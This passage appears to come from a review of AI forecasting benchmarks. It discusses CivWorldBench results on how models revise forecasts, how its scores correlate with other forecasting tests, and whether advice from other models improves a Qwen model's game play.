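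This seems to conflict with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that models revise too little. One possible reason is that a model has to work out whether a news article matters, while in CivWorldBench the change is stated in the prompt. The November study by Lee and colleagues found that models did not consistently revise too much or too little, and that the size of their errors varied by question type.

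Li and colleagues also compared overall scores with ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. They conclude that the game can substitute for tests of real-world forecasting. The evidence is thin because each comparison included only four to six models. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the comparisons gave a significant correlation of 0.73, but general capability could again explain much of it, since an index of general capability also correlates with these rankings.

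Unlike FutureSim, CivWorldBench can test whether forecasts lead to better decisions. A Qwen model played the game, and other models advised it on its plans. In short trials from 36 worlds, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised Qwen's game score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, compared with trials in which Qwen reviewed its own plan. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score by 0.66 points, although Kimi was better than either at ordinary forecasts. In one game, Qwen had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus corrected this and advised it to spend its remaining gold on a single defender, which saved two cities. Li and colleagues suggest that good advice depends more on understanding opponents and the effects of actions than on ordinary forecasting, but four advisers are too few to establish this.
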